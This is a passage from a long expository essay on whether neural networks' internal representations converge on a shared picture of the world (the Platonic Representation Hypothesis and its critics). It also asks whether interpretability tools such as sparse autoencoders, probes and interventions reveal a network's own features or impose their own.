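People have metamers too, but the yellow on the screen is a reasonable match for yellow light in most of what we do with colours, whereas a patch of noise is no substitute for a dog. A stronger objection is that the researchers had to search for these inputs, which no camera would ever produce and which training gave the network no reason to handle well. Confusing them with dogs may not affect how the network handles real photographs. Metamers are therefore better evidence that a network does not recognise dogs by the properties people use than that its representations of real dogs are wrong, for which they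 are poor evidence.

Feather and colleagues found that the metamers people could not recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks as well. Those networks had learned the same task, so the task did not require them to treat the noise as a dog. The mismatch may therefore be more than a difference between human categories and the network's own. Training the networks to resist adversarial changes made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but did not remove the gap between human and network recognition.

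## Do different networks arrive at the same representation, and is it the world's?

Many networks with different designs and different training data form similar internal representations. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another, which had been trained on different photographs. The combination still worked with only a simple trained layer in between. In 2022, Jack Merullo and colleagues connected an image network to a language model through a single linear map, and the language model could then answer questions about pictures. Results like these would be hard to explain if internal representations were arbitrary filters. But the networks could also be similar because they all have the same filter, so similarity alone doesn't show that they represent the world accurately.

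In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of the world. They argue that the networks agree because they are all getting closer to reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and large networks are supposed to recover the things that cast them.

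### Comparing networks that have no common coordinates

A vision network may turn a photograph into 768 numbers and a language model may turn its caption into 4,096, and no place in one list corresponds to a place in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compare the similarities that each network assigns to the same set of items. If f(x) is the list of numbers for item x, the similarity of two items is

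K(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) · f(x₂),

and the table of all these similarities is the network's kernel. Rotating a representation leaves its kernel unchanged, so two networks can have the same kernel without having the same individual variables. To compare pictures with text, the researchers took images from Wikipedia with their captions and treated each image and its caption as one item.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how well two kernels agree. For each item, one lists the k most similar items according to each network. The score is the share of entries that the two lists have in common, averaged over all items. Here is an invented example with five captioned pictures and k = 2:

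| Item | Nearest two in the vision network | Nearest two in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | bat, penguin | bat, penguin | 2 |
| Penguin | robin, whale | robin, trout | 1 |
| Bat | robin, penguin | robin, whale | 1 |
| Whale | trout, penguin | trout, bat | 1 |
| Trout | whale, penguin | whale, penguin | 2 |

The lists share seven of their ten entries, which gives a score of 0.7.

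Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that could solve more of a standard set of tasks had more similar kernels, while weak networks differed from the strong ones and from each other. They also compared vision networks with language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. Language models that matched a vision network more closely also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. But the scores between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remainder is noise or real disagreement.

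### Why might networks converge, and on what?

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations are good for a hundred tasks than for ten, so networks that learn many tasks have less room to differ. Second, if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to come close to it. Third, trained networks tend towards simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to grow with size and lead networks to the same few options.

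The argument from simplicity is the least secure. It requires that what is simple for one network design is also simple for another. Even with the same design, Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks had different internal representations, though only one of them came from ordinary training.

The hypothesis also needs an account of what the networks are converging on. Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world that consists of a sequence of separate events. Every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence. A contrastive learner, a common type of network, trains by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Huh and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best such learner ends up with

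f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + a constant.

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If cups and saucers each make up a tenth of all observations, a random pair will be a cup and then a saucer one time in a hundred. If nearby pairs are a cup and then a saucer five times in a hundred, the logarithm is log 5. Each event has one picture and one sentence, so these frequencies are the same for events, pictures and sentences. A learner trained on pictures therefore arrives at the same kernel as one trained on text.

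Research on colour gives some support for this outside the idealised world. Abdou and colleagues found that language models arrange colour words in a way that somewhat matches how people perceive the colours. Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in small photographs.

The proof assumes that observing an event loses nothing, which excludes cases like the robot's mirror. It therefore can't show that networks overcome the limits of their input. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse and that a belief in free speech is hard to show in a picture. They suggest that the amount of information two inputs share limits how closely networks can agree. In a preliminary test, language models matched vision networks better when the captions were more detailed.

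### How much agreement is chance?

The score of 0.7 for the five animals is very weak evidence of agreement. Each list contains two of only four other animals, so two random lists share half their entries on average, and a quarter of all the ways of pairing these pictures with these captions give 0.7 or more. In general, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for lists of k neighbours among n items. Like Huh and colleagues, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used 1,024 items and ten neighbours in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The score expected by chance is then just under 0.01, so 0.16 is well above it.

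Other measures have a chance level that depends on the networks being compared. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole table of similarities between items, including items that are far apart. When a representation has many dimensions and there are few items, accidental correlations are unavoidable, and Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. Larger models usually have wider layers, so they get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. Depth also raises scores by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

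Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions many times, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and repeating the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then find a threshold τ that no more than 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

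For the animals τ is 0.8, so the calibrated score is zero.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and other measures of overall geometry fell in the same way. The nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. A measure that depends on the exact distances between close neighbours showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near which, but not on a common overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations, and see it as refining the Platonic one, because networks with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours.

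### Do the nearest neighbours stay the same in a larger collection?

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, there may be only one other car. Both networks will then choose it as the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car, because there is nothing better. Among millions of pictures, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give this example and report what happened to the scores of one vision network, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA:

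| Neighbours counted | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

When they instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 even in the largest collections. The fall in the score between pictures and text is therefore not just an effect that larger collections have on every pair of networks.

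A defender of Huh and colleagues could point out that chance agreement falls much faster than the score as the collection grows. The score for ten neighbours is about 14 times the chance level in the small collection and about 12,000 times in the large one. Koepke and colleagues answer that two identical representations would agree on neighbours at every scale, so a score of 0.008 shows only partial agreement, however unlikely it is by chance. This seems to rebut the claim that the representations are becoming the same, but the ratio does show that the language model has some information about fine distinctions between pictures.

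With a million pairs, agreement with the vision network on the nearest ten items no longer rose much with the language model's ability, but agreement on the nearest 1 per cent did. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with newer language models. Agreement levelled off as scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rose, but partly continued to rise with how well the models predicted text. The vision network, DINOv2, was kept fixed, so its limits might explain the levelling off, but the same thing happened with larger versions of DINOv2.

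Captions leave out much of what is in a picture, which could explain the remaining gap. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language networks then reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement that vision networks have with each other, on a measure that compares the rank order of all distances. The figure was 83 to 92 per cent on CKA, which mostly reflects a few large differences. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently.

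One of their results doesn't fit this summary well. Among photographs of a single class, where only fine distinctions are left, agreement reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision networks. The networks' orderings matched better within a class than across the whole collection, but they should have matched much less well if the networks shared only coarse categories.

### Relations and distances

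Gröger and colleagues compared a measure of nearby relations with measures of overall distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that these measures differ both in how much of a collection they cover and in whether they compare distances. They therefore chose a measure that covers the whole collection without comparing distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. If the items were villages, this tree would be the shortest set of roads that connects them all. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

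The tree score behaved almost exactly like the neighbour score for the same 204 pairs of networks. After calibration, it was above chance for every pair, and it generally rose with model size. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on relations across the whole collection, not only those between neighbours.

They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree about its length. If the lengths are d₁ and d₂, after rescaling each network's distances to a common size, the weight is

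w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where a smaller τ (a different quantity from Gröger and colleagues' threshold) makes the test stricter. The last two columns show how much of the original score was left:

| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Neighbour score left | Tree score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

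The last row does not imply a large mismatch, because at that setting even a mismatch of 10 per cent makes a link worthless. The first two rows suggest that lengths typically differ by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. That is modest unless the distances vary little to begin with, as they often do in spaces with many dimensions. A more informative result is that the advantage of larger models shrank as the test became stricter. Their representations are more alike in which items they group together, but hardly more alike in the exact distances between items.

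### Where the studies conflict

Gröger and colleagues say that local structure is shared, and Koepke and colleagues say that only coarse structure is, but they are largely describing the same result. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection, which is local compared with the whole but coarse compared with the nearest ten out of 15 million. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that enlarging a collection while keeping the number of neighbours fixed tests agreement at shorter distances, so at least part of the fall in agreement comes from the change of scale.

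The disagreement between Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues is more substantial, and Shi and colleagues object to both. A tree, like the shortest road network connecting a set of villages, always links each point to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of those that two trees shared in the vision and language networks they studied, so the tree score is mostly another measure of nearest neighbours. The other shared links are more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that they increase with model size. You and colleagues have therefore shown less about global structure than they claim.

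But Gröger and colleagues have not ruled out global convergence either. Their threshold for CKA depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions, and in some model families it rises faster with model size than the score does. In the LLaMA family, calibration changed the correlation between size and agreement from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the networks, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

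A failure to agree on distances may also matter less than it seems. Shi and colleagues analyse two learners that train on the same data with different contrastive objectives. If D is the squared distance between two items in the first, the squared distance in the second is

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a constant. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The farther item is still farther, and every item keeps the same neighbours in the same order, but CKA counts the two learners as different. Both have learned the same relation and express it on different scales. In another simple model, distances depend on the random weights with which training began, even when two runs use the same data. Some of these predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on realistic networks, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch in large models they explain.

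Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as the same representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes idealised learners that agree on all distances, but its main evidence concerns which items are neighbours. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its defenders say which differences they ignore. Almost no two networks will match if they require equal distances, but almost any two will match on few items in many dimensions if they ignore every difference that a linear map can remove.

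### Is the shared structure reality's?

All these studies found that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text represent roughly the same items as similar, to a degree far beyond chance. The simplest explanation is that both have learned how things really are. This explanation predicts that agreement will keep growing as networks improve, whatever data they learn from, and that the remaining differences are mistakes. The levelling off that Koepke and colleagues found counts against this prediction, but not decisively. Huh and colleagues expect full agreement only when the inputs carry enough information, and even a 500-word caption carries less than a photograph.

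*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks share a stable structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that the "statistical model of reality" in the Platonic hypothesis is a probability distribution over events, not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Huh and colleagues could reply that representations can converge to the best encoding of a distribution, as their proof describes. This reply is adequate, but it replaces Plato's ideal reality with a fact about how often things occur together.

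A harder objection comes from the philosophy of mental content. Two networks' representations can match without being about the same thing, or about anything, just as distances in a frog's brain might happen to match those between asteroids. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between models is therefore too weak to support strong conclusions about reality, and that some of it may come from spurious correlations. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test rules out matches due to luck, but not those due to regularities in how people choose and caption pictures. If Wikipedia articles about footballers tend to have photographs taken on grass and captions containing dates, both networks can group the footballers together without registering anything about football. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that a better version of the hypothesis would concern how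 networks use their representations, much as Williams requires a system to exploit a structural match.

### Overlapping Umwelten

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world an organism can sense and act on. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose that systems have similar representations to the extent that they developed under similar constraints. These constraints include an animal's surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, and a network's design, training data and objective.

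On this view, the agreement between today's networks is unsurprising. People chose what to photograph, wrote the captions and named the categories. Most of the networks also have one of a few designs, some inspired by human vision. Bosch and colleagues expect partial agreement, with clusters of similar systems and systematic differences between clusters. A bee that sees ultraviolet is not making an error that a larger brain would correct, although on the Platonic reading whatever a system doesn't share with the best ones is an error.

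Bosch and colleagues support this mainly with differences between animals, between people, and between people and networks. The evidence about animals is strong, but their example of how people and networks differ, the texture bias of image classifiers, is weaker than it used to be.

The hypothesis also risks explaining any result, because agreement between two systems can be attributed to similar constraints and disagreement to different ones. To make it testable, researchers have to describe the constraints first and then predict which systems will cluster together. Bosch and colleagues suggest training networks on smell or echolocation, or with unfamiliar designs and objectives, to find where the agreement stops. Networks that learn to predict the results of actions would be another useful case, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among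 them as largely unexplored.

The Umwelt and Platonic hypotheses are less opposed than they sound, because the world is one of the constraints that systems share. Bosch and colleagues accept that vision, touch and echolocation may all register solid obstacles. They attribute this to an overlap in what different animals need, but the animals share that need because walls stop all of them. The main dispute is over how much of a representation the world imposes on every system in this way.

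### Human practice and human instruments

*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper, accepts both the evidence for convergence and the mathematics, but argues that neither has anything to do with Plato. A kernel records only relations between items, and Huh and colleagues' proof ends in a statistic about which observations occur together. The paper explains the convergence with Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Wittgenstein observed that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. On this reading, categories are useful groupings of this kind, and pictures and words go together because people use both in the same activities, within the limits that physics sets.

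Such activities change, so the structure that networks converge on should change too. In photographs and writing from 1975, telephones appear with hall tables and address books, and today they appear with cameras and maps. Networks trained on material from one period should agree with each other more than with networks trained on material from the other. The convergence studies do not test this, because their collections came largely from the present-day web. Confirming the prediction would not show that the networks are wrong about telephones, since where people keep telephones and what they use them for really have changed.

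A related argument is that adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures to the training data would cover much more of the world, but still only as human instruments measure it. People designed the satellites according to their theories, chose the resolution and decided which regions to photograph. Medical scans reflect the categories of medicine, and the methods that reveal protein structures limit what can be observed. There may also be no single representation that works at every scale, because concepts in physics do not always carry over from one scale to another. Temperature, for example, is the average energy of moving particles in a simple gas but something different in radiation.

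This argument is a strong reason not to treat agreement as confirmation. Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports were true, and comparing many networks trained on the same web pages can be a similar exercise. Networks may also agree on some features because any efficient method would produce them. Edge detectors, for example, encode almost any natural photograph well, so finding them in many networks is little evidence of whether the networks also agree on dogs or trees. Researchers are also more likely to notice and report features they recognise.

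The argument does not show that networks represent only the human world and not the real one. Drawing that conclusion would be the mistake Stove mocked, of reasoning that because we have eyes, we cannot see. X-ray methods can miss parts of a protein, but people did not invent the folds that the methods find.

### Networks trained on molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test beyond photographs and captions by comparing 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the positions of atoms in space as input, and others take a line of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. For small molecules, the representations of these two kinds of model were more alike than those of the vision and language networks in the original study by Huh and colleagues.

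This seems to be because the two inputs contain much the same information. The molecules were close to their resting shapes, so the chemical formula written as text nearly determines where the atoms are. This fits Huh and colleagues' expectation that agreement depends on how much information the inputs share. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones were also more similar to the best one, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

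The model MACE-OFF was accurate on small molecules, but its representation differed from those of the other good models. It did considerably worse than one of them on a more varied set of molecules. Huh and colleagues allow for such cases, because a system that only has to do one thing well can use a shortcut.

Edamadaka and colleagues gave models trained on materials a set of large, complex molecules unlike anything in their training data. Nearly all the models performed poorly, yet by a measure of shared information their representations were almost the same, because they had all lost the same chemical detail. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore have trusted the models most on the inputs they handled worst.

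On familiar materials, models resembled others trained on the same data, even if their designs differed, whereas on unfamiliar molecules they resembled those with a similar design. Bosch and colleagues would expect both findings, because data and design are constraints. Edamadaka and colleagues see signs of a common representation of physical reality, but they conclude that today's models do not yet encode a truly universal structure.

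Even the agreement among the accurate models comes from a human-made approximation. The models learned to predict energies from simulations that use density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. If the approximation is wrong about some material, the best models will all learn the same error. A chemist can find that error by measuring the material, but not by comparing the models.

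### Which view do researchers take?

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to find out which philosophical view machine-learning researchers implicitly hold. Culcu distinguishes structural realism, the view that structures exist in nature and science discovers them, from structural idealism, the view that people impose structures on experience to organise it and make predictions. Two further categories cover whether anything exists besides structures and whether structures are abstract mathematical objects.

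Culcu began with 27 papers and analysed five. Culcu classified three as structural idealism, none as structural realism, and one in each of the other two categories. The review concludes that the field treats networks as tools for building useful representations, not for discovering truths.

Five papers are far too few to support a conclusion about a whole field. One person chose them, partly because they were easy to follow without specialist knowledge, and classified them all. The classifications are also debatable. For example, Zachary Lipton's 2016 paper on interpretability is classified as idealist partly because of a passage about why people want explanations of a model's decisions, which a realist could equally have written. The sample contains no study of whether networks converge, so it leaves out *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which explicitly compares its view to the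 realist idea that science is converging on the truth.

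## Do interpretability tools show a network's features or add a filter of their own?

Nobody can tell what a network represents by reading a list of thousands of activations. Researchers found the belief states, street maps and character counts described earlier with tools, mainly probes and learned dictionaries, which turn one list of numbers into another, just as a network's layers do. The question about how networks represent the world therefore also applies to how these tools represent networks. A tool's output for an internal state Z may omit something in Z or contain a pattern the tool added.

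### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability researchers first tried to read networks one neuron at a time. They found that many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known one, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if few features occur at once.

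Suppose a layer has two neurons but registers three things, cats, cars and clouds, as directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), cloud = (−0.5, −0.87).

A picture of a car might produce the activations z = 3 × car = (−1.5, 2.6). A sparse autoencoder has to recover "car, strength 3" from z alone. Its encoder computes a weighted sum of z for each item in its dictionary and replaces negative results with zero:

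f = ReLU(Wz + b).

If the weights match the three directions and b is zero, the sums are −1.5, 3 and −1.5, so f is (0, 3, 0). The decoder multiplies each score by its item's direction dᵢ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ẑ, which here equals z. Nobody gives the autoencoder the directions. It starts with random ones, and training adjusts them over millions of activations to minimise

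‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The training loss has two terms, the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty that pushes most scores to zero. A common variant replaces the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Dictionaries for language models have tens of thousands of items or more, and each item needs a label. Researchers collect the passages in which an item is most active, and a person or a language model writes a short description of what the passages have in common. A second model can then test the description by using it to predict where the item will be active in new text.

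Each step assumes something about how the network arranges its concepts. The decoder can only add up fixed directions, so a concept can vary only in strength. The encoder can detect a concept only if a weighted sum and a threshold can pick it out. The sparsity rule assumes that few concepts occur together. In the example, a picture with one cat and one car gives z = (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder scores each at 0.5 instead of 1. A top-k rule with k = 1 would leave one of them out.

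An autoencoder's reconstruction error weights each feature by how much of the activation it accounts for. Networks can rely on features that account for very little, and the autoencoder can drop these with almost no increase in error. Labelling a feature from examples assumes that it means the same thing when it is weakly active as when it is strongly active. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature researchers had labelled "God" might turn out to activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

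The omissions can be large. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a researcher replaces a language model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers had obscured this by reporting the change in average surprise on an ordinary scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse. Leo Gao, who had built some of the largest autoencoders, basically agreed, but also wanted to judge them by how well people can explain their items. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to get right and that a tool that loses information can still be useful.

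### Each design finds concepts of a certain shape

Sparse autoencoders come in several designs, which differ mainly in the encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that each encoder builds in an assumption about the geometry of concepts.

A hypothetical layer might place days along a line by temperature, with cold days at 0, mild days at 1 and hot days at 2. In the standard design, each dictionary item is active on one side of a flat boundary. An item can single out hot days or cold days, but any item active on mild days will also be active on cold or hot ones. A researcher reading the dictionary would find no item for mild days alone, even if the network clearly separated them from the rest. The top-k rule has a different limitation, because it uses the same number of items for every input, while some concepts vary in one way and others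 in many.

Hindupur and colleagues built a new design, SpaDE, that scores an activation by its distance from learned prototypes. A prototype at 1 would pick out the mild days. The team compared the designs on artificial data, partly artificial data and the activations of real networks. Designs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions, and changing the design could reveal some concepts and hide others.

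An interpretability tool predictably distorts its picture of a network's features when its design doesn't suit how the network arranges its concepts. A researcher who already knew that arrangement could choose a suitable design, but she usually doesn't, since it is part of what she wants to find out. Comparing several designs can reveal concepts that some of them miss, but not concepts that all of them miss.

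Gurnee and colleagues used a learned dictionary to find ten features for line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Interventions showed that the curve these features cover is part of the model, but the division into ten probably depends a good deal on the dictionary. Someone who had found only the ten features might have thought that the model sorts lines into ten kinds.

### Dictionaries of different sizes give different units

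Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the true list of a network's features, with none missing and none made of simpler features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both parts of this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

To test whether a dictionary was complete, the researchers moved items into it from a larger dictionary for the same network. Some items improved the reconstruction, so they represented something the smaller dictionary had missed. Others improved it only when they replaced existing items, which suggests that they were finer versions of those items. To test whether items were simple, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split an item for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The second dictionary had 2,304 items and accounted for a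 little over half of the variation in the first one's 49,152 directions.

The items in a dictionary depend on the random numbers with which training begins, as well as on the dictionary's size. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 items on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only those numbers. The dictionaries shared just 30 per cent of their items.

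Defenders can reply that each run may find a different part of a much longer list, so that all the items are real but no dictionary is complete. That would explain the 30 per cent figure, but not the Einstein item, which is a unit in one dictionary and a compound in another. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers look for units by other methods or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

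The choice of units is an old problem in the philosophy of science, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues count it among the problems on which interpretability needs philosophers' help. Carl Craver argued in 2007 that what counts as a part of a mechanism depends on what one wants to explain. A cardiologist divides the heart into chambers and valves to explain how it pumps, and into kinds of cell to explain how the beat spreads, and both divisions are correct. But for Craver, something is a part only if changing it changes what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does changes it.

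By this standard, "Einstein" and "scientist plus Germany plus famous person" can both be good descriptions of the same activations, for different purposes. The dictionary would mislead someone who took its items for the only ones, much as a road map misleads someone who thinks it shows every path. The dictionary has a more serious flaw if it includes an item that makes no difference to anything the network does.

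### Interpretable features in untrained networks

If a tool reports meaningful features in a network that has learned nothing, those features are not evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and random networks, for reconstruction and for how well a language model could describe the features the autoencoders found.

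The autoencoder may be recovering structure that is already in the activations. A network with random weights still gives each token its own list of numbers, so its activations identify the word "river" as reliably as a trained network's do. An item that is active on "river" is therefore accurately labeled "river". Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or that the random layers may produce such a structure. In either case, the item represents something about the input that the network did not learn.

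The result does undermine the use of these average scores as evidence that an autoencoder has recovered what a network learned. Items from trained networks were more often abstract than those from random networks, meaning they were active on many different words with something in common, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness and always running the same analysis on a random network, much as researchers use shuffled captions to calibrate similarity scores.

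*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made the tool random instead of the network. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. Such crippled dictionaries did almost as well as ordinary ones on the usual tests:

| Test | Partly random dictionary | Fully trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Describing items in words | 0.87 | 0.90 |
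| Detecting properties from a few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random dictionaries still learned something from the activations, so some of their success was real. But if random directions score this well, a good score is no reason to think that the trained directions are the network's own features.

A practical test supports the same conclusion. If dictionary items were a network's own concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should need fewer examples than one built from raw activations. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, including conditions with few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage. Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that autoencoders are for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas all these tests used concepts people had chosen beforehand. That is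 a fair reply, and it also means that an autoencoder's findings are suggestions that a researcher still has to confirm by some other method.

### A probe can find what the network never uses

A probe is trained on labels, so the researcher's categories are part of the tool. Labelling the pieces "black" and "white" at first made Othello-GPT look worse than it was. A probe can also make a network look better than it is, by learning the property itself instead of detecting it in the network.

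In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test whether a probe reads information from a network or learns the task itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "river" might always be tag 12, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo can't have learned tags that the researchers made up afterwards, so a probe that predicts them has memorised them. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the two tasks is called its selectivity.

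| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the small network could learn almost any set of tags, so its 97.3 per cent is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than its first but higher selectivity, so the first layer may have scored higher because a probe can tell words apart more easily there.

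Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT, another language model, uses the information that probes find. They removed from its activations everything that a weighted sum could use to detect a given property, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words. The size of this drop did not correlate with how well a probe had detected the property. Much of what probes find may therefore matter little to the network.

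### What an intervention does and does not establish

Probes can't show that a state affects behaviour, so researchers change the activations and look at what happens to the output. If the output changes as predicted, the changed state can affect behaviour, but this doesn't establish that the network ordinarily uses that state for that purpose.

A layer of two numbers is enough for a counterexample. Let h₁ be 1 when a text is in English and −1 when it is in French, and suppose that no later layer uses h₁. Let h₂ be 0 for every real text, although later layers would react to it if it ever changed. A researcher examines the direction

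v = (1, 1)/√2.

English texts lie at 0.71 along v and French texts at −0.71, so v works perfectly as a probe. The researcher moves a French text along v to where English texts lie, which adds (1, 1) to its activations and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). Now h₂ is 1 and the output changes. The output doesn't depend on v for real texts, but this change makes v seem to be how the network represents language.

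Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this effect in 2023, called it an interpretability illusion, and reported examples in real language models. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that good explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the reported examples resulted from how the researchers had trained and tested their method. The dispute is partly over how common dormant pathways such as h₂ are. Neither side thinks a successful intervention settles the matter on its own.

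An intervention that has little effect is also inconclusive. In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one layer's contribution to a language model, later layers often made up for part of the loss. A researcher who saw little change in the output might wrongly conclude that the layer did nothing.

An intervention gives stronger evidence when it tests a more detailed prediction, because many disturbances will change a model's answer. The interventions on Othello-GPT tested a whole set of legal moves at once, and a dormant pathway would be unlikely to produce that set by chance. Most interventions on language models test something much simpler, such as whether a text becomes more cheerful.

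### Are single neurons understandable after all?

In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. If they are right, part of the mixing that autoencoders were supposed to undo was never in the networks. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made this case in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

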